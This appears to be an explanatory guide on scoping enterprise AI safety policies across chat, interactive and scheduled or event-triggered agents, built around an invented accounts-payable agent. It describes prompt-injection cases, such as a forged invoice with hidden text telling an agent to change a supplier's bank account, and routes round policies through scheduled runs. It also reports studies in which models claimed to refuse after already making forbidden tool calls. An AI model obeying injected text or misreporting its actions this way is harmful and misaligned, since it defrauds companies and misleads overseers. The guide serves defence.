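# Applying AI safety policies to chat, interactive agents and automatically triggered agents in enterprises

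## The three kinds of run and what a policy's scope means

Companies run the same AI models in three ways. In the first, a person chats with a model. In the second, a person starts an agent, which is a model with its own instructions and tools for searching, reading and changing things in other systems. In the third, an agent starts with nobody present, at a set time or when a new email, file or record arrives. A safety policy, such as a rule against emailing bank details to outsiders, can apply to one of these and miss another, sometimes because an administrator chose that and sometimes without anyone noticing.

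A *run* is one execution of an assistant or agent, from what starts it to its last action. In a *chat*, a person writes each request to a general assistant and reads each reply. An *interactive agent* has its own instructions and tools, and a person starts it by sending a message. An *automatically triggered agent* starts on a schedule or in response to an event. A *coverage gap* exists when a policy, an approval step or a log does not cover some kind of run, whether or not anyone intended it.

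### One accounts-payable agent, four ways to start it

Suppose a company's accounts-payable department, which pays suppliers' bills, has built an agent that can search purchase orders, read the invoice mailbox, draft payments, change supplier records and send email. A clerk can ask the company's general assistant about the same invoices in chat, or message the agent directly ("match this week's invoices to their purchase orders"). The agent also runs every night at 2:00 and whenever an invoice email arrives.

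The company is invented, but Microsoft sells something close to its agent. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, that product monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the data, matches the vendor and creates draft purchase documents for a person to review. (Settings in such products change from month to month and many help pages carry no date. Undated descriptions hold for late 2026.)

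| What starts the run | Who supplies the input | Who sees the output | Who can interrupt | Whose time a wrong block costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question in chat | The clerk, one request at a time | The clerk, reply by reply | The clerk, after any reply | The clerk's, for as long as rewording takes |
| A message to the agent | The clerk, plus whatever the agent reads along the way | The clerk, mostly at the end | The clerk, while watching | The clerk's, who can do the job by hand |
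| The clock, at 2:00 | Whoever saved the instructions, plus the day's new records | Nobody until morning | In practice nobody | The morning shift's, once someone notices |
| An invoice email | The sender, who may be anyone with the address | Nobody at the time; later, whoever opens the draft | In practice nobody | The clerk's, and the supplier's, who waits for payment |

A person wrote the request for the nightly run in advance. Glean's *Schedule triggers* describes how this works in one product (Glean sells a workplace search tool, an assistant and agents). A user saves a message or form entries along with the schedule, and every later run reuses them, but the material the agent finds changes from night to night. Glean also advises builders to give scheduled agents a clear output, such as a Slack message, an updated record or a drafted email, because an agent that only replies in conversation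 is less suited to background work. The advice is sensible, but it means that runs with no reader tend to be the ones that change something.

The email case differs again because the input comes from outside. The *trigger payload* is the data and instructions that a trigger passes to the agent when it starts a run. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the payload reaches the agent as a message that can contain both information about the event and directions for handling it. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* gives "Use content from Body" as the default text for one database trigger, and the body of an invoice email is whatever the sender typed.

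The last two columns of the table give opposing reasons about whether a policy should stop the 2:00 run on its own. Nobody can step in at that hour, which is a reason to stop it. But a *false alarm*, a match on something harmless, can then leave forty invoices unmatched until someone asks why, while the clerk in chat would only have to reword a question.

### Tool calls, write actions and prompt injection

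A model produces text. To do anything else, it makes a *tool call*, a request to search, read, send or change something in another system. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The accounts-payable agent makes a read-only tool call to look up a purchase order. Tool calls that draft a payment, change a supplier's bank account or send an email are *write actions*.

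*Prompt injection* is text in a message or document that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions. Glean's *Policies and examples* compares it to SQL injection, an older attack in which a database treats typed-in data as commands. The attacker doesn't need access to the assistant. Google explains in its Workspace help pages that an attacker can share malicious content with a user, who then refers to it in a prompt without meaning any harm.

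A forged invoice might contain a hidden instruction, in white type, to replace the supplier's bank account number. If a clerk asks about that invoice in chat, the model reads the instruction, but the clerk reads the reply and may find it odd. In the email-started run, the attacker's email both starts the run and supplies the instruction, and no person is involved before the write action. A company can have employees look at incoming invoices first. Microsoft's *Payables Agent* guidance mentions that this lets them spot fraud before the agent handles the invoices.

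### The parts of a policy

A policy combines a scope, a check and a response to a match. The *scope* is the set of users, agents, tools and kinds of run to which the policy applies. For the invented company, one policy might read:

- Scope: all users, the accounts-payable agent, the email-sending tool, automatically triggered runs only.
- Check: does the recipient's address lie outside the company and its list of known suppliers?
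- Response: stop the tool call.

This policy stops the agent from emailing a stranger at 2:00, but the agent can still do so at 10:00 if a clerk starts it with a message. Neither the check nor the response shows this.

Glean's *About agent access policies* describes a real example of this structure. An administrator narrows a policy by users and groups, by agents and folders, by tools and by kind of run, then writes a condition and picks an action. The policy applies only to calls that meet every restriction and the condition, so each added restriction reduces its coverage. One of Glean's sample policies deliberately excludes chat and removes documents labelled "Confidential" from search results only in the two kinds of agent. An employee with permission to read such a document can still find it through chat, but an agent working for that employee cannot find it through search.

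### Glean's "Apply this policy to" setting

For its general security policies, which cover threats such as prompt injection and harmful content, Glean reduces the choice of runs to one setting. In Glean's *Configuring Policies*, "Apply this policy to" offers three targets, and an administrator can select one or more:

- Glean Assistant: messages that people send in the main chat interface.
- Interactive agents: agents that start in a chat-based interaction begun by a user.
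- Automated agents, which Glean elsewhere calls automatically triggered agents: agents that run on a schedule or start when content changes.

An administrator disables a policy by choosing the option "No agents", so a disabled policy is one with an empty scope.

Glean says that letting the targets differ allows a company to phase in a control. For example, the company can audit a new policy in the assistant to see how it affects users before enforcing it strictly on background agents. If the company selects only the assistant for that trial, the policy doesn't apply to the nightly and email-started runs until the trial ends.

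Some runs are hard to classify under these definitions. Glean's *Types of agent triggers* lists chat messages, input forms, content changes and schedules as ways to start an agent. A clerk who types an invoice number into a form is present, but the definition of interactive agents mentions only chat. An older version of Glean's policy instructions was stricter and limited the interactive agents target to agents "with a chat message trigger".

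In Glean, if an administrator has switched scheduling on, a user can put an "auto mode" agent on a personal schedule even if the builder chose "Manually run". (Auto mode agents follow one set of instructions instead of steps laid out by the builder.) The user doesn't need edit access, and the agent's configuration stays on "Manually run" afterwards. So the accounts-payable agent can be interactive at 10:00 and automatically triggered at 2:00. Because the kind can change from run to run, an administrator who sorts agents by their configured trigger will misclassify some runs.

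### Where the categories blur

Runs started from Slack, the workplace messaging service, are the hardest to classify. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, a builder can have an agent respond to every message in a channel or only to messages that mention its handle. If the accounts-payable agent responds to every message, a run starts when one clerk writes to another, "the Hartley invoice looks wrong again". The clerk supplied the input but did not address it to the agent and may not be waiting for it to answer.

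Vendors sort this case differently:

- Glean requires a chat message trigger for an agent that a builder publishes to a Slack channel, according to Glean's *Customize question detection for agents in Slack*, and the agent can then reply to questions that nobody addressed to it. By its trigger, it counts as interactive.
- OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), current as of April 29, groups Slack with "other non-interactive surfaces", because Slack cannot pause a run while each user logs in.
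- Anthropic's Claude Tag, a beta product that puts the model Claude into Slack channels, reads untagged messages by default and usually does nothing with them. Anthropic's *When Claude responds* limits longer pieces of work on untagged messages to kinds that someone in the channel has asked Claude to pick up. Scheduled work has separate controls.

Under Glean's *Content triggers*, a new Slack message can also count as a content event and start an agent automatically, even when another company's bot posted it. The same message can therefore start an interactive agent or an automatically triggered one, depending on which trigger the builder picked. If an administrator has ticked the box for only one of these two kinds of run, whether the policy applies depends on the builder's choice.

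Glean's *Independent agents overview* describes a newer type of agent, still in beta, that can monitor a shared channel without any user's session and can start from a message, an event or a schedule. Glean distinguishes these agents from both interactive and scheduled agents, and none of its three policy targets is specific to them.

A person can also start an interactive run and leave it unattended. Suppose the clerk asks for a reconciliation of the whole quarter at 17:30 and goes home. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), published on April 22, advertises agents that run in the cloud and keep working while the user is away. For developers, OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* promises infrastructure that keeps agents running for days. The clerk's run is still labeled interactive, but by 17:35 nobody is watching it, just as nobody is watching the run at 2:00. Any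 policy that relies on the clerk to notice a strange step has lost its safeguard.

The message that starts a run is not necessarily from a person. OpenAI's *Trigger workspace agent runs* describes how a company's own software can send an agent a line of text as input. The software receives a link to the conversation but cannot currently retrieve the agent's answer through the same interface.

Under Glean's specification for agents, a parent agent can also hand work to subagents, which have no trigger of their own, and it receives only their final result. If the clerk's interactive agent passes supplier checks to a subagent, the clerk reads only the parent's summary of that result. The three targets sort agents by what starts them, so it is largely unclear which policies apply to an agent that only another agent can start. A company could reasonably expect the parent's policies to carry over,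 but it should test that before relying on it.

The hand-off can also happen in plain chat. Glean's *Route requests to agents* lets an administrator send matching questions from the general assistant to a chosen agent. The clerk types a question into the assistant and sees a notice that an agent is answering. That question then involves two policy targets, the assistant and the agent.

The table's four columns are a better guide to setting a policy's scope in such cases than the product's label. An agent that answers Slack messages not addressed to it and can change supplier records has more in common with the run started by an email than with chat, whatever its trigger.

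### Checked, stopped, recorded

People who call a run "covered" may mean that it is checked against a policy, that it can be stopped, or that it is logged. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Suppose the company applies its prompt-injection policy only to chat and interactive agents, with blocking on. The forged invoice arrives at 23:10 and starts the agent automatically. No policy checks that run and nobody is there to stop it, but the run history lists its steps. The next morning, a clerk asks the agent to review the same invoice. The policy matches and stops this run, which does no harm and also leaves a record.

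Whether a policy checks a run depends first on the policy's scope, which its status label may not show. In deployments with an added set of controls for outside applications, Glean labels a policy "Active" if either the part for Glean's own assistant and agents or the part for outside applications is active. The nightly run can therefore go unchecked even when the policy is correctly labeled "Active". Glean also warns that a mistyped rule in an agent access policy lets the call through, even if the run is in scope.

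A policy or a person can stop a run. Glean's *AI Security Overview* says that a policy set to block ends the run and logs an issue, while one set to flag logs the issue and lets the run continue. Anthropic puts a Stop button in the Slack thread where Claude is working, which helps if someone has the thread open. Developers can request cancellation of a Glean run, but the agent may already have sent a payment request, for example, and Glean's *Create agent run* cautions that even a failed run does not prove that work in outside tools has stopped.

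Microsoft says Copilot Studio's Activity page shows an agent's triggers and reactions step by step, but Glean's list of security issues includes an entry only when a policy matches. If Glean's list has no entry for the 2:00 run, either the policy found nothing wrong or it never applied to that run.

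## Listing what runs, what starts it and whose access it uses

Before setting a policy's scope, an administrator needs to know which agents the company has, what starts each one and whose access rights it uses. The company can record this in an inventory. Each way of starting an agent needs its own row, because the same accounts-payable agent may use a clerk's access at 10:00 and a manager's at 2:00.

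### How to build the inventory

1. List the agents. Take them from each product's admin pages and compare the result with the company's identity directory, where user and software accounts are registered.
2. List everything that can start each agent: its own triggers, schedules that individual users have set, other agents that pass work to it, and automated flows elsewhere that call it. Give each its own row.
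3. Name an owner, meaning a current employee who can explain what the agent is for and can switch it off.
4. Record the credentials for the trigger and for each tool. They may belong to the user, the builder or the agent itself. Note any API keys, which are passwords that software uses.
5. List the write actions the agent can take.
6. List the policies whose scope includes this row. Read the scope settings, not the policy's name.

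Some products give administrators an incomplete list of what is running. Google has an admin page for reviewing and pausing the flows that employees build in Workspace Studio, its tool for automating office tasks. According to a note in the instructions, the page lists only newly created flows by testers on an allowlist. Older flows keep running but don't appear there.

For Copilot Studio, Microsoft's identity directory, Entra, is a useful second source. *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*, a KBY Technologies trade report from November 30, 2026, says that every new agent now gets its own Entra identity and that administrators can't opt out. Agents built before May 2026 may still have an older kind of registration, so a search for the new identities will miss some. Even an agent with its own identity can open the supplier database with the manager's login, so the directory isn't enough to fill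 in the credentials column.

OpenAI's admin console shows a workspace's agents. Its Compliance API, an interface for audit software, provides each agent's full configuration, which should fill most of that agent's row.

An agent without its own trigger can still run every night if an automated process calls it. According to *The Agent Your Flow Can't Call* (Gomez, 2026), some Copilot Studio agents accept calls from flows in Power Automate, Microsoft's general automation tool, while others accept them only from a Copilot Studio workflow. Which applies depends on a choice the builder made at the start. An administrator who checks only the agent's own triggers would record such an agent as interactive.

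### The finished rows for the accounts-payable agent

Suppose the accounts-payable manager built the agent in a product that uses the clerk's credentials when a clerk is present and the manager's when nobody is. The company's prompt-injection policy covers chat and interactive agents, and a second policy bans automatically triggered runs from emailing strangers. A third policy hides suppliers' bank details from the group "Interns".

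| What starts the run | Owner | Credentials | Write actions | Policies that cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question in chat | IT department | The clerk's | None | Prompt injection; the interns rule, if an intern is asking |
| A message to the agent | Accounts-payable manager | The clerk's | Draft payments, change supplier records, send email | Prompt injection; the interns rule, if an intern is asking |
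| The clock, at 2:00 | Accounts-payable manager | The manager's | Draft payments, change supplier records, send email | Emails to strangers |
| An invoice email | Accounts-payable manager | The manager's | Draft payments, change supplier records, send email | Emails to strangers |

The agent in the last row should worry the company most, because it can change supplier records with a manager's access and no policy checks the outsider's email for prompt injection.

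### Why the trigger changes the identity

The agent needs a login to open the invoice mailbox or the supplier database. When a clerk sends it a message, the product can use the clerk's login, asking the clerk for it if necessary. When the agent runs at 2:00, nobody is there to ask, so the product needs credentials that someone stored earlier. The obvious source is the person who set up the agent.

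Copilot Studio has run automatically triggered agents with their builders' access. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* says builders can connect a trigger only through their own account, and only to events in systems they can access. If a tool is set to request the user's login, Microsoft explains, the agent sends a message asking for it and can't continue without an answer. For unattended runs, the builder must therefore set every tool that needs a login to use *author credentials*, also called "maker credentials", which give the tool the builder's access rights instead of those of the person the agent serves.

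This affects people who message the same agent. Microsoft says that if a builder has connected a tool with author credentials, the agent uses those credentials whenever anyone uses the agent. A clerk who messages it at 10:00 might then read or change records that only the manager's account can open. Adding the nightly schedule in Copilot Studio could therefore change the second row of the table as well as the third. Microsoft warns builders about this before they publish an agent with a trigger.

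### What changed in Copilot Studio in 2026

Microsoft has started to offer triggers that run with end-user credentials. They were due to enter public preview on July 30, 2026, according to a Microsoft notice that itelio republished. The "end user" appears to be a colleague who accepts a shared agent and lets it run on their behalf. If a clerk switched on the email trigger, later runs would use the clerk's access, which is narrower than the manager's. The agent could not use the access of the supplier who sends the invoice, because the supplier has no account.

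Existing triggers built in Power Automate work as before, so the preview doesn't correct any row already in the inventory. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Share Autonomous Agents to End Users (Run-Only)* (2026) gives January 2027 as the planned date for general release of this kind of sharing.

Microsoft has also built a setting that blocks author credentials. Another notice republished by itelio gives the setting's general release date as August 25, 2026. The block is off by default, and administrators can turn it on for an environment (a separate area with its own agents and settings) or a group of environments. Once it is on, every tool of every agent there immediately requires the end user's login. Microsoft warns that agents started by a schedule or an event will fail for lack of credentials. An administrator who turned on the block only to stop clerks from using the manager's access would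 also stop the nightly invoice run.

The same instructions state that "all agent triggers must involve an active user". They make no exception for the triggers in preview, even though those are meant to run in the background with end-user credentials. A company that wants both features should first try them together in a test environment.

Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) describes a less drastic control, planned for general release in September 2026, that prevents builders from sharing agents that rely on author credentials. The manager could keep the nightly run but couldn't let clerks message the same agent. A forged invoice would still start a run with the manager's access.

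Announced dates for credential features are unreliable. cloudscout.one's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation* includes an earlier notice that scheduled the new triggers for June 2, 2025, almost fourteen months before the preview. The block on author credentials was originally due on September 19, 2025, according to handsontek's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication*. Administrators should therefore fill in the credentials column from the company's own settings, not from announcements.

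### How other products choose the identity

In ChatGPT, OpenAI's workspace agents can use the connection of the person who starts them, where the app supports it. Slack can't pause a run for each person to log in, so OpenAI says agents there generally rely on a shared connection that belongs to the agent or one that the builder configured. A clerk who asks the same question in both places may therefore get an answer based on their own access in ChatGPT and the agent's access in Slack, even though the clerk started both runs. Administrators can use roles to allow only builders they trust to publish agents with shared connections.

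ServiceNow, which sells software for managing IT and office work, separates the right to start an agent from what the agent may do. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025), access control lists settle only who may start it. The builder then picks an identity:

- A *dynamic user*, the default, takes on the roles of whoever or whatever started the agent.
- An *AI user* is a separate account with fixed roles. If those roles are broad, a clerk with few rights can start an agent that does things the clerk could not.

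*Role masking* limits the roles an agent can use, but only when the agent runs as a dynamic user. An automatically triggered agent has no individual user, so it runs in a system session, where ServiceNow says role masking still applies. The mask is worth checking closely in that case because no individual user's roles limit the agent. If the builder chooses an AI user instead, role masking doesn't apply, so the builder has to limit that account's roles.

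In Google Workspace Studio, new flows have the same data access as their creator by default, according to Google. *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026) describes a tighter arrangement, in which each flow gets its own login with only the permissions its tasks require. The creator's access is presumably the upper limit, and the flow's login narrows it. For example, a flow that sends email through Gmail can't open files in Drive, even if an attacker hijacks it through prompt injection. The restriction would help the accounts-payable agent less, because its job is to read a mailbox and send email, so a hidden instruction could still make it forward invoices.

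Google's administrators can also choose whether colleagues see an action under the flow's name or its owner's. This setting doesn't affect the flow's access, and the audit logs record both the flow and its owner either way.

Microsoft's newest option gives the agent its own account. Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, announced agent accounts on October 15 for agents that belong to the organization and outlast any one person's role. These accounts solve a problem with author credentials. If the accounts-payable manager who built an agent changes jobs, the agent's nightly run still depends on access that IT ought to remove.

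Agent accounts need regular review. Microsoft describes their access as "persistent, accumulative", whereas access used on behalf of a user lasts only for the request. An agent that is given one team's files after another may end up with more access than the manager had.

### A rule for interns that misses an intern's request

The rule that hides bank details from the group "Interns" works in chat, where an intern who asks for Hartley's account number gets an answer without it. Suppose the department also keeps a shared list of small jobs that a scheduled agent works through every night using the manager's credentials.

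1. At 16:00, the intern adds a line to the list: "Please send me Hartley's bank details for the payment form."
2. At 2:00, the schedule starts the agent, which reads the line as a job.
3. The agent makes a tool call to look up Hartley's record, using the manager's login.
4. The policy software checks whether the manager belongs to "Interns". The manager doesn't, so the rule doesn't apply.
5. The agent emails the bank details to the intern. The policy on emails to strangers doesn't stop it, because the intern has a company address.

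Whoever wrote the rule was thinking of the person who wants the information, but the software checked the account that requested it. Nothing malfunctioned, and the intern may not have meant to get around the rule.

Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* explains the mechanism in one product. Conditional Access is Microsoft's system of rules about who can open which company resources. Before an agent can open one, it needs an access token, a digital pass issued by Entra. Each token has exactly one subject, the identity that receives it, and the policy applies to that subject:

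- If the agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user, the subject is the user. A rule for "Interns" applies when an intern is signed in.
- If the agent uses its own identity, the subject is the agent, and an administrator has to scope the rule to agents.
- If the agent has its own user account, the subject is that account. Conditional Access can't currently select such accounts by group membership, so adding the agent to "Interns" would not help.

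By the same logic, when an agent uses the manager's stored login, Conditional Access checks the manager. The inventory should also include API keys, because when a tool uses one, the agent never requests a token from Entra and Conditional Access doesn't apply.

The company could attach the rule to the supplier records so that no scheduled run returns bank details to anyone, or it could run the agent under an account that can't read those fields. Either change would also block legitimate jobs on the list, which somebody would then have to do by hand. Microsoft's new end-user triggers wouldn't solve this case if the manager still owned the schedule, because the intern's line on the list is only input.

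### New agents don't inherit existing policies

The inventory goes out of date whenever someone builds another agent. Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture*, a training unit on its data protection product Purview, warns that existing policies apply to a new employee through groups and scoping rules but don't cover a new agent instance until an administrator includes it in each relevant policy. Microsoft's *Discover active agents and assess coverage gaps* adds that a data loss prevention policy, a rule that keeps sensitive data from leaking, can apply to "all users" and still not cover an agent.

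The protections available for an agent depend on the product it belongs to. For example, data loss prevention is available for Copilot Studio agents but not for Security Copilot agents. Microsoft's *Decide where policies need agent-specific configuration* therefore tells administrators to check first whether a protection exists for that type of agent, and then whether the policy includes the specific agent instance. An empty cell in the last column of the inventory can mean either that nobody configured the protection or that it isn't available for that type of agent.

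Conditional Access is a partial workaround. Administrators can apply a policy to a blueprint, the template from which agent identities derive, and the policy then covers identities created from it later. But Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* cautions that policies for all users don't include agents' user accounts, which need a separate policy.

Agents can also end up in groups by accident. *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) reports a test on an agent's user account in a demonstration directory. Dynamic groups add members automatically by rule, and a common rule for "all member users" matched the agent. An agent in such a group can receive licenses, applications and files meant for employees. Adding one condition to the rule excluded the agent and kept the human user. A similar condition, with an empty text value instead of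 "null", matched neither of them and gave no error.

The test shows that, within one directory, "all users" can exclude an agent from a policy that restricts access but include it in a group that grants access. One test can't show how often this happens. An administrator should check whether the policy and the group include the agent before filling in its row.

### How autonomously enterprise agents run

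Unattended runs like those in the last two rows of the table are a standard feature of enterprise products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents, 13 of them enterprise platforms, as of December 31, 2025. The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent from public sources and did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

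The index rates autonomy from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the agent acts alone and the user observes. On enterprise platforms, people set up triggers, actions and limits with some AI assistance (L1 to L2). Once deployed, the agents often run at L3 to L5, started by an event such as a new email, without human involvement during the task. The six products the index names here are Glean, Google Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit.

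HubSpot's Breeze agents have the same split. Their actions require approval by default, but automatically triggered agents can work in the background without it. The index's entry *Glean Agents* rates the deployed agent L5 and lists no approval step, although a user can stop the agent at any time.

These ratings apply to the most capable agent that a customer could readily configure, so they describe what the products allow rather than how companies use them. Vendors have also changed their products since 2025. Still, Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 69 of the 104 safety-related entries on enterprise agents. Vendors may have safeguards they don't disclose, but a company can't expect to complete its inventory from their public pages.

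### Forbidding event triggers

A company can also forbid event triggers altogether. In Microsoft's *Data policy example*, an administrator opens a data policy, selects the environments to cover and blocks the "Microsoft Copilot Studio" connector. Builders who then try to add a trigger get an error and a suggestion to contact an administrator.

Microsoft's reasons are data theft and unwanted usage. Unwanted usage is easy to underestimate. For example, a trigger that fires every ten minutes sends the agent 144 messages a day, and each counts toward the bill.

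For the accounts-payable department, the ban means that forty invoices wait until a clerk starts the agent in the morning. But a forged invoice can't start a run at 23:10, and a clerk is present when the agent reads it. This may suit a department that handles a few dozen invoices a day, but for one that handles several thousand, the ban removes most of the reason for having the agent.

Blocking the Copilot Studio connector probably stops more than event triggers, because Power Automate flows also use it to call agents, according to Gomez. That includes flows that a person starts deliberately. The block may also miss some triggers. Microsoft's instructions cover builders who try to add a trigger, not triggers already in place, and the triggers in preview since July no longer depend on Power Automate. After switching on the block, the administrator should check that the 2:00 run has stopped.

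A ban could also push employees toward agents that the company doesn't control. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* (2026) reports that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned AI agents for work, although that figure doesn't show whether bans contributed.

Data policies apply to selected environments, so the company could forbid triggers wherever any employee can build an agent, and allow them in one environment where every agent has a named owner and an account with only the access it needs.

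## Deciding which policies should cover which runs

In the accounts-payable department, only the ban on emailing strangers covers runs triggered by an invoice email. Whether that is a mistake depends on how those runs differ from a clerk's chat. Five differences could justify applying different policies to them.

### Five reasons to treat unattended runs differently

The company can skip the policy that checks employees' prompts for abuse or pasted customer data on the 2:00 run, because nobody types anything then. The manager wrote the nightly instructions weeks ago, and checking them once, when the manager saves them, is about as good as checking them every night. The company still needs to check what the agent receives. When an invoice email starts the agent, the trigger payload takes the place of the prompt, and it was written by someone outside the company.

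The second difference is that outsiders can start the run. Microsoft advises builders of autonomous agents in Copilot Studio to verify that a triggering event is authentic, for example by checking an email's sender. Checking the sender stops crude forgeries, but not an attacker who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox. This risk justifies a stricter policy for runs started by email, but it doesn't justify exempting chat, because a clerk may ask about a forged invoice there too.

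Outside text can also reach runs that no outsider starts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a set of recommendations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests *taint tracing*, which means mapping how untrusted data moves through a system. In the accounts-payable department, the map might show that text from an invoice enters a supplier record at 23:10 and that the scheduled agent reads that record at 2:00. An administrator who thinks of the nightly run as purely internal would miss this.

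Disruption from false alarms depends on how a policy responds to a match, so a company can reduce it while still covering unattended runs. False alarms are the main argument for excluding these runs, because they can leave the morning shift with forty unmatched invoices. Glean recommends starting every new agent access rule by flagging matches for 7 to 14 days before filtering or blocking anything. Even a block under these rules stops only one tool call. The agent gets an error and carries on, so a suspicious email need not hold up the other invoices.

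Fourth, nobody reads the output of an unattended run before it takes effect. In plain chat, a bad answer does no harm until someone acts on it. Glean offers an "agent alignment check", which compares an agent's write action with the user's request and the agent's instructions. Glean calls the check critical for risky cases such as automatically triggered agents that write without confirmation.

An interactive agent may also act before the clerk reads anything, and its reply can be misleading. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026) describes a test run in which the small model Qwen3-8B replied that it could not carry out a request, although according to the log it had already read a restricted file without the required approval. A clerk who saw only the reply would have assumed nothing had happened. The lack of a reader is therefore a good reason to treat agents differently from plain chat,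 but a weaker reason to treat scheduled agents differently from interactive ones.

Finally, an unattended agent can repeat an error many times before anyone notices. IMDA warns that agents' speed makes it hard to stop unauthorized actions in time, and that a mistake in one step can spread to later ones. Suppose a supplier changes its invoice layout and the agent starts reading invoice numbers as amounts. A clerk processing invoices one by one would probably notice by the second, but the nightly run could draft forty wrong payments. So could the clerk's own agent, if the clerk asks it to reconcile a whole quarter and leaves it unattended. A limit on write actions per run would help regardless of what started the run.

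### Leaving out chat and leaving out the schedule

Glean's sample rule for confidential files covers both kinds of agent but not chat, which shows that a company can have a good reason to exempt one kind of run. Glean applies the rule after the search tool returns its results, and the agent continues with the remaining documents.

The exemption makes sense because an employee who finds a confidential contract in chat already has permission to read it, and the contract goes no further unless the employee shares it. An agent, however, could paste a paragraph of the contract into an email to a supplier. If the agent uses its builder's access, it could also show the contract to people who aren't allowed to see it.

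The rule has a cost, however. A purchasing manager who asks an agent to compare supplier contracts may get an answer that omits the confidential ones, perhaps without any sign that something is missing. It also has limits:

- It applies to one search tool, so a tool that opens files directly needs its own rule.
- It depends on someone having labeled the document.
- The manager can copy text from chat and paste it into a message to the agent.

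Its name is misleading too. Glean calls the example "Hide confidential content from automated agents", but the scope also includes interactive agents.

An administrator may exempt runs from a policy because something else protects them, or only because interruptions annoy people, and the setting looks the same in both cases. The administrator can tell which it is by asking what else protects the exempt runs. When chat is exempt from a policy on confidential files, the employee's own permissions still apply and only the employee reads the output. A scheduled nightly run that is exempt from the prompt-injection policy may have no other protection. But if the agent can only read purchase orders and write a summary for the manager, its lack of tools for changing records is a reasonable safeguard.

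### One policy for every kind of run

The simplest option is to apply every policy to every run. If an administrator instead chooses policies separately for each kind of run, five policies and three kinds of run require fifteen decisions, and anyone who reviews the settings later has to work out the reason for each. Gaps are also hard to notice. Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types* warns that an agent can run for months without coverage and the system gives no alert.

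A uniform policy also prevents people from moving a blocked request to another kind of run. For example, a policy that covers only chat might block a clerk's request for a list of every supplier's bank details, but the clerk could save the same request as a scheduled instruction and get the list when it runs. The clerk needn't be dishonest to do this, because people who get an error message often try another way.

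However, a single setting has to suit very different situations. A setting mild enough for chat may be too weak for a stranger's email at 23:10. Making it strict enough for the email will probably interrupt clerks all day, and after enough complaints the administrator will loosen it for everyone.

Products also limit how uniform a policy can be. In Microsoft's Purview, for example, agents in Microsoft 365 Copilot can have the full set of information protections, while Anthropic's enterprise Claude agents get none. Where Purview can't protect an agent, Microsoft tells administrators to document the limit, rely mainly on detection and accept the remaining risk. A company could announce one data protection policy for all its agents that has no effect on some of them.

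A better arrangement is a common minimum for all runs, with additions for particular kinds. Glean's agent access policies allow this, because the most restrictive outcome wins when several apply to the same run. The accounts-payable department could have two:

1. A base policy flags emails to strangers in chat and in both kinds of agent.
2. An additional policy blocks those emails in automatically triggered runs.

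The clerk's email to a new supplier then goes out at 10:00 and leaves an entry for review, while the same email at 2:00 is blocked. If the base policy blocks a request, such as one for every supplier's bank details, scheduling the request doesn't avoid the block. Narrower policies can only add restrictions, so they can't allow the nightly run to do something the base policy blocks. The base policy should therefore contain only rules that the company is willing to enforce everywhere.

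The drug company MSD does something similar when it approves agents, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on what they may do and how closely people oversee them. Every agent gets some review, but the lowest levels get only a light one, while the middle levels get an impact assessment and higher levels get an architecture review and testing where appropriate. MSD is also building software that enforces policies while agents run, and it won't enable higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place.

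### Whether safe behavior in chat carries over to tool use

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in chat also refuses it when it has tools. The results are mostly discouraging for a company that might leave agents out of a policy because it trusts the model.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models in six regulated fields, including finance, employment and law. The models had mock tools and received requests for data they should not access. Most of these requests used jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's safety training. The study used three versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. One was neutral, one added a safety reminder, and one encouraged tool use. Fixed software rules checked every tool call for forbidden actions. The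 experiment produced 17,420 usable runs, including controls with harmless requests.

In a "GAP" run, the model refuses the request in its final reply but has already carried out the forbidden action through tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 such runs, about one in twenty, even with the safety reminder, and every model had some. GPT-5.2 did worst when the system prompt encouraged tool use, making a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused in words.

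The next table gives the percentage of runs in which each model made no forbidden tool call, whatever it said in its reply.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety reminder | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

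Claude's lead is smaller than it looks, because with the neutral prompt it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs in which a model used a tool, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek's odd improvement in the last column also came mostly from using tools less.

In four of the six fields, the test counted any call to a tool that read sensitive data as forbidden, so some of those calls may have come from models that then declined to pass the data on. The calls would still violate a company rule against opening those records.

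Cartagena and Teixeira also tried blocking the forbidden calls. The models attempted them about as often as before, but under the neutral prompt the share of replies containing personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points. Having a policy in force didn't make the models more careful, so a policy has to cover the run and stop the call.

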